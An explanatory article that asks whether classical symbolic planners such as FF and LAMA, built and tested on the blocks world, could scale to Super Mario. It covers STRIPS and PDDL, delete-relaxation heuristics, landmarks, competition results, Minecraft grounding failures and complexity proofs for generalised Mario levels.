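# Could blocks-world planners scale to games such as Super Mario? Symbolic planning and learned control

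## What does a blocks-world planner do, and what does Super Mario demand?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that work out a sequence of actions before any are carried out. The field dates from the 1960s, and its best-known exercise is the blocks world, in which the task is to restack blocks on a table in a given order. Super Mario Bros., the platform game Nintendo released in 1985, also requires a long sequence of actions to get from a start to a goal. Whether the same programs could play it depends on what a planner must be given before it starts and how much of that the game provides.

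### A problem with three blocks

A blocks-world problem might have three blocks, with C on A, and A and B on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner may move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

A classical planner is a program that takes a start state, a goal and a description of all actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It represents the blocks with facts such as On(C, A), which means that block C is on block A, rather than with a picture. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. In an example with three blocks, the start state is On(C, A), On(A, Table), On(B, Table), Clear(B) and Clear(C), where Clear means that nothing is on the block. The goal is On(A, B) and On(B, C), and any state that contains both facts satisfies it.

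Actions come in the form of operators. An operator lists the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. In lecture slides by Hauskrecht, the operator Move(x, y, z), which takes block x off y and puts it on z, looks like this:

- Preconditions: On(x, y), Clear(x), Clear(z)
- Facts made false (the delete list): On(x, y) and Clear(z)
- Facts made true (the add list): On(x, z) and Clear(y)

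Facts in neither list stay as they were. If s is the current state and a is an action whose preconditions hold in s, the next state is (s − Delete(a)) ∪ Add(a). Without this convention, somebody would have to write down every fact that each action leaves unchanged, such as that moving C leaves B where it is. Fleck's university lecture notes, *Automated (classical) Planning*, say that such lists of unchanged facts invite bugs, because whoever writes them will always forget a line.

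This operator fails when z is the table. It requires Clear(Table) and then deletes it, so once one block has been moved to the table, no other block can be moved there. Lascarides points out the problem in teaching notes for the University of Edinburgh and adds a separate operator for moves to the table. A version in Hoffmann's collection of planning problems has three operators: block to block, block to table, and table to block. With those, the plan runs as follows.

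| Move | Facts deleted | Facts added | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C from A to the table | On(C, A) | On(C, Table), Clear(A) | All three on the table |
| B from the table to C | On(B, Table), Clear(C) | On(B, C) | B on C, with A beside them |
| A from the table to B | On(A, Table), Clear(B) | On(A, B) | A on B on C |

There are 31 legal sequences of three moves from the start state, and only this one reaches the goal. A program can find it by trying them all.

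The puzzle is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who discussed it in the 1970s. The obvious method, finishing one part of the goal before starting the other, fails. If the planner first moves C out of the way and puts A on B, it can't put B on C without taking A off again. If it starts by putting B on C, that takes only one move but leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three. To solve the puzzle, a planner has to start on one subgoal, switch to the other, and then return to the first.

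### From one puzzle to a general method

The search procedure is not specific to blocks. *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2025) defines a classical planning problem by six things: a finite set of states, a known start state, a set of goal states, a set of actions, a function that gives exactly one next state for each permitted action, and a cost for each action. The planner can observe everything, and actions take no time. Problems that break these conditions have other names, such as temporal planning when actions have durations, or conformant planning when the start state is uncertain.

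The operator format comes from STRIPS, a program that Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described for use with a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. One of their examples, push(k, m, n), moves an object k from place m to place n. It requires the robot and the object to be at m, deletes those two facts, and adds that both are at n. Fikes and Nilsson warned readers not to confuse this operator with the routine that drives the robot's motors. The operator changes a list of facts inside the planner, while the routine pushes the object. Someone has to write both and make sure they agree.

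Since 1998 most planners have read their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which grew up with the International Planning Competition. A PDDL task comes in two files. The domain file holds the kinds of fact and the operators, and serves for any number of blocks. The problem file holds one case. In the notation that Brown University teaches its students, the case above comes to a few lines:

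```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects A B C)
  (:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
         (clear B) (clear C))
  (:goal (and (on A B) (on B C))))
```

The planner receives only a domain file and a problem file. For blocks world, a student can write both in an afternoon. For larger tasks, Katz and colleagues say that writing an accurate and compact description is often the bottleneck in using a planner.

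### How the blocks world became a standard test, and what Brooks had against it

Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics* describes an MIT system from around 1970 that used a camera and a robot arm to examine an arrangement of white wooden blocks against a black background and build a copy of it. Terry Winograd's programs of the same period worked with imaginary blocks. Hoffmann traces the blocks-world planning problem to Winograd's 1972 thesis, while Slaney and Thiébaux's *Blocks World* dates it to the 1960s and calls it by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since then.

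Convenience explains much of this. Early planning researchers could rarely run their programs side by side, so they showed results on puzzles that everybody knew, and *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* names Sussman's puzzle among these unofficial benchmarks. Its section on *Benchmark Problems* adds that subgoals in the blocks world can interfere with one another, and that anyone can make a harder problem by adding blocks. Slaney and Thiébaux defended their years of work on the domain by arguing that an artificial problem lets researchers prove theorems and run systematic experiments. That is a good reason to use the blocks world to study search, but it doesn't show that search is the main difficulty in other domains.

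MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks pressed the second point in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). He complained that in most AI programs "the creator gets to tell the program the facts", on the assumption that vision researchers would one day deliver the same facts from a camera. Which facts are useful also depends on the task. In a classic puzzle, a monkey must reach some bananas. A description of the boxes, the bananas and which objects are above others is enough to solve it, but doesn't help decide whether the bananas are rotten. Brooks argued that traditional AI had shown sophisticated reasoning in "impoverished domains", and that its researchers hoped this reasoning would carry over to richer ones.

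Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS for Shakey, a robot that worked in specially prepared rooms. The rooms were bare apart from large blocks and wedges, and the walls were one colour with dark rubber baseboards. The builders painted neighbouring faces of each block different colours so that the edges would show up on camera. Brooks attributes Shakey's success to this preparation.

The objection describes well what planners leave out, but it does not prove that nobody can fill the gap, and Brooks's own camp had a similar one. Brooks cites Pengi, a program by Agre and Chapman at MIT that played a video game using a network of logic gates and a fixed order of priorities, without a classical planner. Like the planners, Pengi was given its objects already separated, as icons, and did not have to find them in the screen image. Brooks also granted that his robots, which did simple things in messy surroundings,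 seemed to complement the planners, which did complex things in tidy ones.

### Mario as a control problem

Much of the research on Mario uses Infinite Mario Bros., Markus Persson's open-source clone of Nintendo's game, which generates new levels automatically. *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012* (Togelius, Shaker and colleagues) reports that the organisers of a series of AI competitions that began in 2009 rebuilt the clone so that other programs could control it, and removed every source of randomness. Pressing the same buttons in the same situation therefore always has the same result, as classical planning requires.

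The screen shows part of a two-dimensional level from the side, with Mario, the ground and its gaps, platforms, enemies, coins and power-ups. In the rules described by Schäfer (2025) in *Comparing an A-Star and a Monte Carlo Tree Search based Agent*, Mario can be small, big, or big with the power to throw fireballs. Touching an enemy moves him down one state, or ends the run if he is already small. Falling into a gap also ends the run. To complete the level, he must reach the pole at the far end within a time limit.

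The player controls all this with a direction pad and two buttons, one for jumping and one that makes Mario run or throw. Five inputs have some effect, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but many are redundant because pressing left and right together has the same effect as pressing neither. Schäfer reduces them to 12. The interface of the RL Competition's *Infinite Mario*, from another contest in 2009, also has 12 combinations (3 × 2 × 2), since the player chooses left, right or neither, whether to jump, and whether to run.

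A controlling program must choose one of these combinations every 40 milliseconds, or 25 times a second. (This is the clone's rate; the 1985 console game runs at about 60 frames a second.) One second of play therefore allows 12²⁵, or about 10²⁷, different button sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 30 billion years to check them all.

The number overstates the difficulty, because many of those sequences have the same or nearly the same result. Pressing the jump button again in mid-air changes nothing, and two runs that differ in one step often end a pixel apart. But the number does reflect how much smaller the unit of action is in Mario. "Put B on C" is one step in the blocks world, however long the arm takes, whereas jumping onto a platform in Mario takes many consecutive decisions, and no button means "jump onto the platform".

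The input a program receives depends on the version of the game. The competition software supplied a grid of 22 by 22 cells around Mario, with some extra numbers. The RL Competition's interface listed the visible tiles and six values for each monster in view, so the length of the description changed with the number of monsters. Neither input is a list of facts in the planner's sense, but both are very different from raw images. DI-engine's *gym-super-mario-bros*, a version of the console game for machine learning, supplies a colour image of 240 by 256 pixels, or 184,320 numbers, and offers seven button combinations in its simple setting.

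Work on such games relies on several terms that the three-block problem could do without. A simulator, or forward model, is a program that returns the true next state for a given state and action without revealing its rules. The one that Schäfer used is a copy of the game engine without the drawing routines, so that a program can try out a jump while the real Mario stands still. A world model is a learned predictor of what follows an action, and it may take the form of a neural network, a set of symbolic operators or a program. (Fikes and Nilsson used the same phrase for what is now a state.)

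Other systems use a policy, a rule that maps what the player observes directly to an action, without looking ahead. The policy is usually a trained network. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to collect more reward, such as points for distance covered.

A problem is partially observable when the current observation does not determine the full state. The three-block planner does not face this difficulty because its list of facts is complete, but a Mario player does whenever something that matters lies beyond the edge of the screen. In 2010 the competition's organisers deliberately increased the difficulty by including levels that fork into two paths, where only one leads on and the player cannot tell in advance which.

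### Four questions in one

Whether a blocks-world planner could scale to Mario depends on who supplies the model, who supplies the facts, what guides the search, and whether there is time to plan.

In the blocks world, a person writes the model as three short operators. For Mario, a person could try to write operators for every enemy, ledge and power-up, use the game's simulator, or have a program learn the rules from play. The simulator gives perfect predictions but, unlike hand-written operators, contains no preconditions or add lists for a planner to inspect.

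A planner needs facts about the current state as well as operators, so even a perfect set of operators is useless to a program that has only pixels. Someone, or some learning procedure, must also decide which facts to represent. On(A, B) is an obvious choice for blocks. For Mario, a useful fact might be that a platform is within reach at the current speed, but neither the grid nor the image contains a label for that.

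A planner can try all 31 sequences without guidance, but with 10²⁷ it needs a heuristic to choose which state to search next. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal. In Mario, the distance to the end of the level is easy to compute, but at a fork it may favour a dead end.

The blocks don't move while the planner works, so it can spend a second or an hour on the three-block problem and the start state will still hold when it finishes. According to Brooks, robots that sensed, modelled, planned and then acted often needed one to five minutes or more for each cycle, whereas Infinite Mario Bros. requires 1,500 decisions a minute.

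## Why can classical planners solve large abstract problems?

Three blocks allow 13 arrangements: six single towers, six with a tower of two and one block beside it, and one with every block on the table. Ten blocks allow 58,941,091, and 18 allow about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ (Helmert, 2026, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, lecture course, University of Basel). A computer that checked a billion arrangements a second would need almost 19 years to check all those for 18 blocks. Yet at a planning competition in 2000, a program called FF found a plan for a problem with 50 blocks in 1.27 seconds.

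FF needed to examine only a tiny part of the state space because it used the operators alone to estimate roughly how far each state was from the goal. It also helped that a wrong move in the blocks world is easy to undo.

### Estimating distance by ignoring delete lists

FF, short for Fast-Forward, searches forward from the start state. It computes the state each permitted action would produce, chooses one of those states and continues from there. It chooses using a heuristic, which estimates the distance to the goal. A program that only planned car journeys could use the straight-line distance to the destination, but FF has to accept any PDDL task, including ones its programmers never saw. It therefore derives the estimate from the task description, as Bonet and Geffner (2001) also did in HSP, a planner that competed in 1998.

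Both planners simplify the problem, solve the simpler version approximately, and use the size of that solution as the estimate. The simplification, called the delete relaxation, ignores every action's delete list, so facts are added but never removed. If C moves from A to the table, On(C, A) stays true alongside On(C, Table), so C is in two places at once. No action can undo what another has achieved, so the planner never needs to repeat an action.

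*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) describes a way to solve the relaxed problem in two passes. The forward pass collects facts in layers. Layer 0 holds the facts of the start state, and each later layer adds the facts that one more round of moves could make true. For the three-block problem, in which C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C, the layers are as follows.

| Layer | New facts | Moves that add them |
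|---|---|---|
| 0 | On(C, A), On(A, Table), On(B, Table), Clear(B), Clear(C) | None (start state) |
| 1 | On(C, Table), On(C, B), On(B, C), Clear(A) | C to the table, C to B, B to C |
| 2 | On(A, B), On(A, C), On(B, A) | A to B, A to C, B to A |

All the goal facts are present by layer 2, so the forward pass stops there. The backward pass then picks a move to produce each fact it needs. On(A, B) first appears in layer 2, so the planner picks "A to B". That move requires Clear(A), which first appears in layer 1, so the planner picks "C to the table". (Moving C to B would work equally well.) On(B, C) also first appears in layer 1, so the planner picks "B to C". Everything else these moves require is true at the start. The relaxed plan has three moves, so the estimate is 3.

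The real plan also takes three moves, but the estimate isn't always exact. The table below compares it with the true distance for the start state and some nearby states.

| State | Estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 |
| C moved to the table | 2 | 2 |
| C moved to B | 3 | 3 |
| B moved to C, with C still on A | 3 | 4 |
| C moved to the table, then A to B | 2 | 3 |
| C moved to the table, then B to C | 1 | 1 |

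A planner that always continues from the state with the lowest estimate first moves C to the table. Of the six moves then possible, only moving B onto C lowers the estimate to 1. Moving A onto B then reaches the goal. The planner avoids both of the mistakes that make this puzzle awkward for a program that completes one subgoal at a time, even though the estimate is too low after either mistake. For example, if B is moved onto C too early, the real plan has to take B off and put it back, but in the relaxed problem B still counts as being on C after it has moved away.

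FF can compute the estimate quickly, which matters because it does so for every state it examines. The number of layers can't exceed the number of actions, and the backward pass never has to reconsider a choice. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is NP-hard, as Hoffmann explains in *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2005), meaning that no known method stays fast on every case as problems grow. FF instead finds a relaxed plan that is usually short.

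HSP's estimate is cruder than FF's. It estimates how many actions each goal needs separately and adds the numbers, so it counts an action twice if two goals depend on it. In an example from Hoffmann and Nebel, one action prepares the way for two others, each of which achieves a goal. HSP estimates four actions, while FF correctly estimates three.

FF also uses the relaxed plan to choose which actions to try. It considers only actions that would make true at least one of the facts the relaxed plan needs after its first step. In a factory scheduling domain at the 2000 competition, FF examined 637 states to solve one of the larger tasks. Those states had 523,030 successors in total, and this rule kept 7,663 of them, or about 1.5%.

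### Landmarks, and planners that use several estimates

The blocks world was one of the domains where FF's estimate worked poorly. The competition version had a robot arm that could hold one block at a time. Because the estimate ignores delete lists, the arm still counts as empty after picking up a block, so a relaxed plan can have it pick up several blocks without putting any down. Hoffmann and Nebel attribute FF's results there mainly to rules about the order of goals. Before searching, FF compares the goals in pairs and decides which should come first. During the search, it discards states where it seems to have achieved a goal too early.

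FF solved about two thirds of the harder blocks tasks in the competition. System R, a planner that works on one goal at a time, solved all of them, but it took 892 seconds on the 50-block problem that FF solved in 1.27 seconds. Hoffmann and Nebel suspect that FF failed when it stacked too many blocks that later goals required it to unstack.

*Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) extended goal ordering to the steps in between. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a task. In the three-block problem, Clear(A) is a landmark because A starts underneath C and must be clear before it can move. The two goals, On(A, B) and On(B, C), are landmarks by definition.

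Some orders save work, because a planner that achieves a landmark too early has to undo it and achieve it again. In the three-block problem, the order Clear(A), On(B, C), On(A, B) avoids this and matches the three moves of the shortest plan.

Checking whether a fact is a landmark can be as hard as planning, so planners look for the landmarks they can find quickly. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2010) gives an example from logistics. A box has to travel by air from one city to another, so it must at some point be at the first city's airport, and that is a landmark. If there are two planes, neither "in plane 1" nor "in plane 2" is a landmark, but "in plane 1 or in plane 2" is. LAMA, which won the main non-optimal track of the 2008 International Planning Competition, estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks it has yet to achieve, including any it will have to achieve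 again. At the start of the three-block problem, that count is three.

LAMA is built on Fast Downward, which Helmert presented in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2006). Fast Downward first translates the PDDL files into a more compact form. For example, only one of On(A, B), On(A, C) and On(A, Table) can be true at a time, so Fast Downward can replace them with a single variable for the position of A. It then searches forward and can use several heuristics at once.

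LAMA uses the landmark count and a version of FF's estimate. It keeps a separate queue of states for each instead of averaging them, and takes states from the queues in turn, so that if one estimate is misleading, the search can still make progress using the other. Each estimate also has a second queue for states that the planner reached through a recommended action. Whenever LAMA finds a state that improves on the best estimate so far, it raises the priority of these second queues by 1,000, which normally means that the next 1,000 states come from them. Once it has a plan, it starts again from the beginning and looks for one with a lower total action cost until time runs out.

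Richter and Westphal tested LAMA with different features switched on and off. When every action cost the same, landmarks only moderately increased the number of problems LAMA solved. Landmarks helped much more when action costs differed, because the cost-sensitive version of FF's estimate did badly on its own.

These techniques aren't specific to blocks or aeroplanes, but they all depend on having the operators. To build the layers, the planner needs the preconditions and add list of every action. To find landmarks, it checks what all the actions that could make a fact true have in common. To merge facts into one variable, it must show from the operators that no two of them can be true at the same time.

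A planner that has only Mario's simulator has no operators to inspect, so it cannot derive a relaxed plan, recommended actions or landmarks. Someone has to supply another source of guidance.

### Why the blocks world is forgiving

In the blocks world, the planner can undo any move by putting the block back, so there are no dead ends (states from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal). Super Mario has many dead ends, including every fall into a gap.

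From its current state, FF looks one step ahead, then two, and so on, until it finds a state with a lower estimate. It then commits to that state and discards the alternatives. Hoffmann and Nebel proved that this method, without the shortcuts that discard states, always finds a plan if the task has no dead ends. If there are dead ends, FF may commit to one and have to start again with a slower search that keeps its alternatives open. The proof sets no limit on how long the search takes, and FF failed to solve a third of the harder blocks tasks within half an hour, even though they have no dead ends.

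A program can also solve any blocks-world problem without searching, by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. Each block moves at most once in each phase, so 100 blocks take at most 200 moves. If the program doesn't move blocks that are already in their final positions, with everything beneath them also in place, its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one, because any plan must move each of the other blocks at least once. On the three-block problem, this method happens to produce the shortest plan.

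Slaney and Thiébaux studied this and similar methods in the 1990s and wrote programs that handled ten thousand blocks in under a second. The plans were usually much better than the worst case. Those from the simple strategy averaged about 1.22 times the shortest length on problems of up to about 100 blocks. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) proved that it is NP-hard. Slaney and Thiébaux's program for finding shortest plans handles about 150 blocks.

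Programs without this special knowledge did far worse. IPP, another planner from the 1998 competition, solved 11 of 25 random 20-block problems in under 100 seconds each, but ran for 1,000 seconds without an answer on each of the other 14. In *Blocks World Revisited* (2001), Slaney and Thiébaux examined what separates hard problems from easy ones, described the structure a general planner would have to exploit to do well in the domain, and offered their own algorithms as a standard for comparison.

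The number of states is thus a poor measure of difficulty. Hoffmann and Nebel made a similar point about the other commonly used domains. In almost all of them, a program could in principle find a plan in polynomial time, though not the shortest one. They also said that they had developed FF by watching how it behaved on such examples, including the blocks world. Good results on these domains are therefore only weak evidence about a domain with a different structure.

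### What the competitions show

The International Planning Competition tests planners on many domains, so it is harder to succeed with a trick that works only for blocks. Winners from different years are hard to compare because both the computers and the problems have changed. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) therefore ran 29 planners from competitions between 1998 and 2023 on the same modern machines, repairing the old code where necessary. The test covered 42 domains, with problem sizes adjusted to challenge current planners. Each planner had 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory per problem.

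| Planner | Competition year | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1998 | 37 |
| FF | 2000 | 537 |
| LAMA, first version | 2008 | 644 |
| LAMA, second version | 2011 | 781 |
| Saarplan | 2018 | 926 |
| Levitron | 2023 | 953 |

The best planner of 2023 solved 77% more problems than FF on identical hardware, so the gain comes from better methods. FF held the lead for eight years. The 2004 version of Fast Downward won its competition but solved only 379 problems in this test. Its main legacy is probably the planners that others built on it. Some of the strongest recent entrants, including Saarplan, are portfolios, which run several planning methods.

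Old methods have remained competitive. In the 2023 competition, LAMA came fourth out of 22 in the track that rewards good plans and beat every entrant in the track that rewards speed. Two years later, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) still used LAMA as the reference planner in its tests of three language models on planning tasks. In a few domains, programs older than LAMA perform better. System R, from 2000, solves all 30 problems in the Scanalyzer domain, where almost no other planner solves more than 20.

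### Too many objects in Minecraft

Besides having a simple structure, the competition domains usually include only the objects that matter to each problem, because someone has left out the rest. *MinePlanner* (Hill, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used Minecraft to test what happens when nobody removes the irrelevant objects. In this game, the player moves through a world of cubes, collects them and builds things.

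The benchmark has 15 types of task, from walking to a given place to building a log cabin, each in an easy, a medium and a hard version. The easy version contains little beyond what the task requires. The hard version is meant to resemble a real Minecraft world, with many objects irrelevant to the goal. The log cabin task has more than 4,000 objects, including the surrounding trees.

In other respects, Hill and colleagues made things easy for the planners. A program extracts the objects from the game and writes the PDDL files, so the planners receive complete facts and correct operators. The ground is flat, there are no other characters, the player needs no tools, and each move covers exactly one cube. The planners also had 250 GB of memory and two hours per task.

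Fast Downward solved 6 of the 45 tasks, and ENHSP-20, a planner that can represent coordinates as numbers, solved 8. Neither solved any hard tasks. The clearest case is walking to a given place, where the goal is a single fact of the same kind in all three versions.

| Version | Objects, not counting the ground | Facts in the start state | Fast Downward: translation | Fast Downward: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
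| Easy | 0 | 870 | 41.8 seconds | 0.007 seconds |
| Medium | 12 | 2,079 | 237.7 seconds | 0.015 seconds |
| Hard | 1,071 | 45,043 | Failed | Never began |

Fast Downward was extremely fast once it began searching. The difficulty was an earlier step called grounding, in which the planner replaces the variables in each operator with actual objects. In the blocks world, an operator that moves x from y to z has 6 versions for three blocks and 970,200 for a hundred. The Minecraft operator for breaking a grass cube has nine variables, which stand for the player, the cube, five coordinates and two inventory counts. Fast Downward can rule out many impossible combinations, but on most of the tasks it still ran out of memory before finishing the translation.

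ENHSP-20 grounded nearly all of the easy and medium tasks, since it doesn't need a separate fact for every coordinate, but then usually ran out of time in the search. On the easy version of placing a piece of wood, it found no plan in two hours, while Fast Downward finished in 13 minutes. ENHSP-20 couldn't ground the hard tasks either.

These failures don't show that the tasks are intrinsically difficult. A person walking across the village would ignore nearly everything in it, and the planner would have a much smaller problem if someone deleted the irrelevant objects from the file. But people normally choose what to leave out for planners, and they don't count this as part of the work of solving the problem. A Mario level also contains many bricks and coins that don't affect most jumps.

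Hill and colleagues suggested lifted planning. A lifted planner keeps the variables in its operators and fills them in only for actions that are possible in the state it is examining, so it never builds the full list. Levitron, the planner with the highest total in Lequen and colleagues' comparison, combines a lifted planner called Powerlifted with Maidu, which grounds its operators in the usual way and favours states that contain something new. Levitron solved 953 problems, against 895 for Maidu alone. This result is encouraging, but it comes from competition domains, not the Minecraft tasks, so it doesn't establish that Levitron could handle the village. Researchers are also still working on relevance, and the programme of ICAPS (2026), a conference on automated planning, includes a paper on simplifying tasks by analysing which facts matter.

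A different approach is to find a rule that solves every problem in a domain, as unstacking and rebuilding does for blocks, so that each problem doesn't need a new search. In *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues have a language model propose such rules. The rules refer to general features of a state, such as how many of the required On facts are still missing, and never to particular blocks. A separate program then checks every course of action the rules permit on a set of training problems. If it finds a state where the rules allow no move, or a loop that never reaches the goal, it sends that case back to the language model, which tries again.

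The method produced working rules in 14 of 15 planning domains. The checker proved the rules correct on the training problems, and they also solved all of the held-out test problems. Drexler and colleagues traced the one failure to a feature that their notation could not express. The features come from the predicates in the PDDL file, so someone still has to write those predicates and the operators before the method can start.

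## Is Super Mario harder than the blocks world in principle?

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives little support to the idea that planners might do well with blocks and badly with Mario simply because Mario is harder. Both problems have easy and hard versions. Both count as easy if any plan will do for the blocks and the Mario screen has its normal size.

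### Degrees of difficulty

Complexity theory measures how the work grows as a problem gets larger. A problem counts as easy if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.

- An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.
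- A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

These terms don't apply to a single Mario level, since a program could store the right button presses for it. Researchers have to generalise a game before they can analyse it in these terms. Chess, for example, has to be playable on boards of any size (Costa, 2018, *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*). *PSPACE-Hard 2D Super Mario Games* (MIT Hardness Group, Demaine and colleagues, 2024) generalises Mario by allowing levels of any width and height, any number of objects, a screen as large as the level and an extremely long time limit, but keeps the physics and the enemies' behaviour unchanged.

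| Problem | Difficulty | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks world, any plan | Polynomial time | Unlimited table space |
| Blocks world, shortest plan | NP-hard | Unlimited table space |
| STRIPS planning in general | PSPACE-complete | Finite list of facts |
| Super Mario Bros., normal screen | Polynomial time | Levels of any size; the game forgets whatever leaves the screen |
| Super Mario Bros., generalised | NP-hard (2012), PSPACE-complete (2016) | The game remembers the whole level; limited number of enemies |
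| New Super Mario Bros. and Super Mario Maker games | Undecidable (2024) | Unlimited enemies; no timer, or an extremely long one |

### What makes planning hard

Finding the shortest blocks-world plan is NP-hard. Gupta and Nau traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks, not to the interference between goals in Sussman's puzzle. Suppose that A is on C and D is on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. A can't go onto E until D has moved, and D can't go onto C until A has moved, so one of them has to go on the table first. A single deadlock is easy to resolve. When there are many, setting one block aside may resolve several at once, and the hard part is finding the smallest set of blocks to set aside.

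Small changes to the rules can make the blocks world much harder. Gupta and Nau found that if table space is limited and no block may rest on a smaller one, even the shortest plan can take exponentially many moves.

For STRIPS planning in general, even deciding whether a plan exists is hard. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that this problem is PSPACE-complete. Each extra fact doubles the number of possible states, so 20 facts allow about a million, and the shortest plan may pass through all of them.

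A program can still check whether a plan exists without storing the whole plan. To check whether a million steps could lead from one state to another, it tries every state as the halfway point and checks each half the same way. After 20 halvings, only single steps remain. The program reuses its memory for each attempt, so it holds only a few dozen states at a time, although it may take far too long to finish.

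That method shows that the problem is in PSPACE. Bylander translated the steps of a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, into STRIPS operators to show that nothing in PSPACE is harder. Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. A slightly modified blocks world belongs to a much more restricted class that Bylander proved to be easy.

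Nobody knows exactly how hard planning is in some very simple cases, such as when each operator has one precondition and one effect. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) needed about two weeks of computing to confirm that every solvable problem of this kind with six facts has a plan of at most 39 actions.

### A Mario level that is also a logic puzzle

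*Classic Nintendo Games are (Computationally) Hard* (Aloupis, Demaine and colleagues, 2015; first posted in 2012) proves that generalised Super Mario Bros. is NP-hard. It shows how to turn any 3-SAT logic puzzle into a level that Mario can finish only if the puzzle has a solution.

In 3-SAT, each variable is either true or false. Each clause lists three conditions, and at least one of them must hold. The task is to choose values that satisfy every clause, as in this example:

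1. x is true, or y is true, or z is true.
2. x is false, or y is true, or z is false.
3. x is false, or y is false, or z is true.

Three variables allow eight combinations, and each of these clauses rules out one. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and no known method is fast on every puzzle of that size.

In the corresponding level, Mario first picks up a Super Mushroom, which makes him two tiles tall and able to break bricks. He then reaches a junction for x, where he drops into one passage to make x true or another to make it false. He can't jump back up to change his choice.

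The passage for "x is true" takes Mario beneath every clause that contains that condition, which here is only clause 1. There he hits a block from below, releasing a Star into the chamber above, where it bounces around until he collects it. The passage then leads to the junction for y, and later to the one for z.

After the last variable, Mario follows a long corridor through every clause's chamber. Each chamber contains rotating bars of fire. If he has released a Star there, it makes him invincible for a few seconds and he can pass unharmed. Otherwise the fire shrinks him, and small Mario can't break the bricks that block the way to the flagpole.

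| x | y | z | Clauses with a Star | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | 1 and 2 | The fire hurts Mario at clause 3 |
| True | False | True | 1 and 3 | The fire hurts Mario at clause 2 |
| True | True | True | 1, 2 and 3 | Mario reaches the flagpole |

Because the level is flat, some passages have to cross, and Mario must not be able to switch between them. At each crossing, he must be big to break the bricks blocking the vertical route and small to fit through the gap on the horizontal route. An enemy called a Goomba shrinks him before the gap, and another Super Mushroom restores his size after it.

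A computer can make this translation quickly, and the resulting level is not vastly larger than the puzzle. A fast method for solving every Mario level could therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and through 3-SAT every other problem in NP. However, an ordinary level need not contain a difficult logic puzzle.

### Doors that close again and enemies that count

Mario can use each Star only once, but *Super Mario Bros. Is Harder/Easier than We Thought* (Demaine, Viglietta and Williams, 2016) describes a door that he can open and close repeatedly. It consists of two low tunnels and a Spiny, a spiked enemy that small Mario can't jump on or get past. When the Spiny is in the right-hand tunnel, the left-hand one is free and the door counts as open. Mario can hit a brick from below to bounce the Spiny through a bar of fire to the other side. The fire doesn't harm the Spiny but stops Mario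 from taking the same route.

With these doors, a level can represent a harder kind of logic puzzle, in which the player chooses some of the variables and must be able to satisfy the clauses whatever values the others take. Mario has to go through the clauses once for every combination of those other values. With 20 such variables, he has to make about a million trips, so even a fairly small level can have a very long solution.

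Demaine and colleagues concluded that this version of the game is PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS planning. They also tested their constructions in the original game and designed them to withstand known bugs, including one that lets Mario walk through walls. The earlier NP-hardness proof had assumed there were no such bugs.

The result requires a limit on the number of enemies. *PSPACE-Hard 2D Super Mario Games* points out that without one, the game might need more than a polynomial amount of memory, because the original game includes Lakitu, an enemy that keeps throwing new Spinies.

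MIT Hardness Group, Demaine and colleagues (2024), in *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels*, used unlimited enemies to prove that several later games are undecidable. The number of Goombas in one place serves as a counter. One path through the level adds a Goomba, another removes one, and a third is open only when none are left. A few counters of this kind are enough to build a simple computer, and Mario can reach the flagpole only if its program stops. Marvin Minsky had proved in 1961 that no method can always tell whether such a program will stop. (Planning with numbers that can grow without limit is undecidable too.)

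A program that tries every sequence of button presses will eventually finish any level that Mario can finish. But if it hasn't succeeded after a trillion attempts, there may be no way to tell whether it ever will.

The group built one of these computers on a single screen of New Super Mario Bros. Wii, with eight counters as its memory. To make it work in full, they had to ignore the real game's timer and its rule that stops pipes from producing Goombas when eight are already on the screen. They left open whether the older games are also undecidable.

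### The game with its normal screen

In the 1985 game, the Spiny door would soon stop working, because the game removes enemies that are well off the screen. If Mario could go back, those enemies would reappear in their original positions. Demaine and colleagues proved that with this rule and the normal screen size, a program can decide in polynomial time whether Mario can finish a level of any length.

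Only a fixed number of objects can be on the screen at once, and each has a fixed number of possible positions and speeds. The number of possible situations therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the level. The program lists them all, links each one to those that can follow in the next frame, and searches for the shortest route to the flagpole. The game's apparent randomness doesn't prevent this search, because it comes from a stored number that changes by a fixed rule at every frame.

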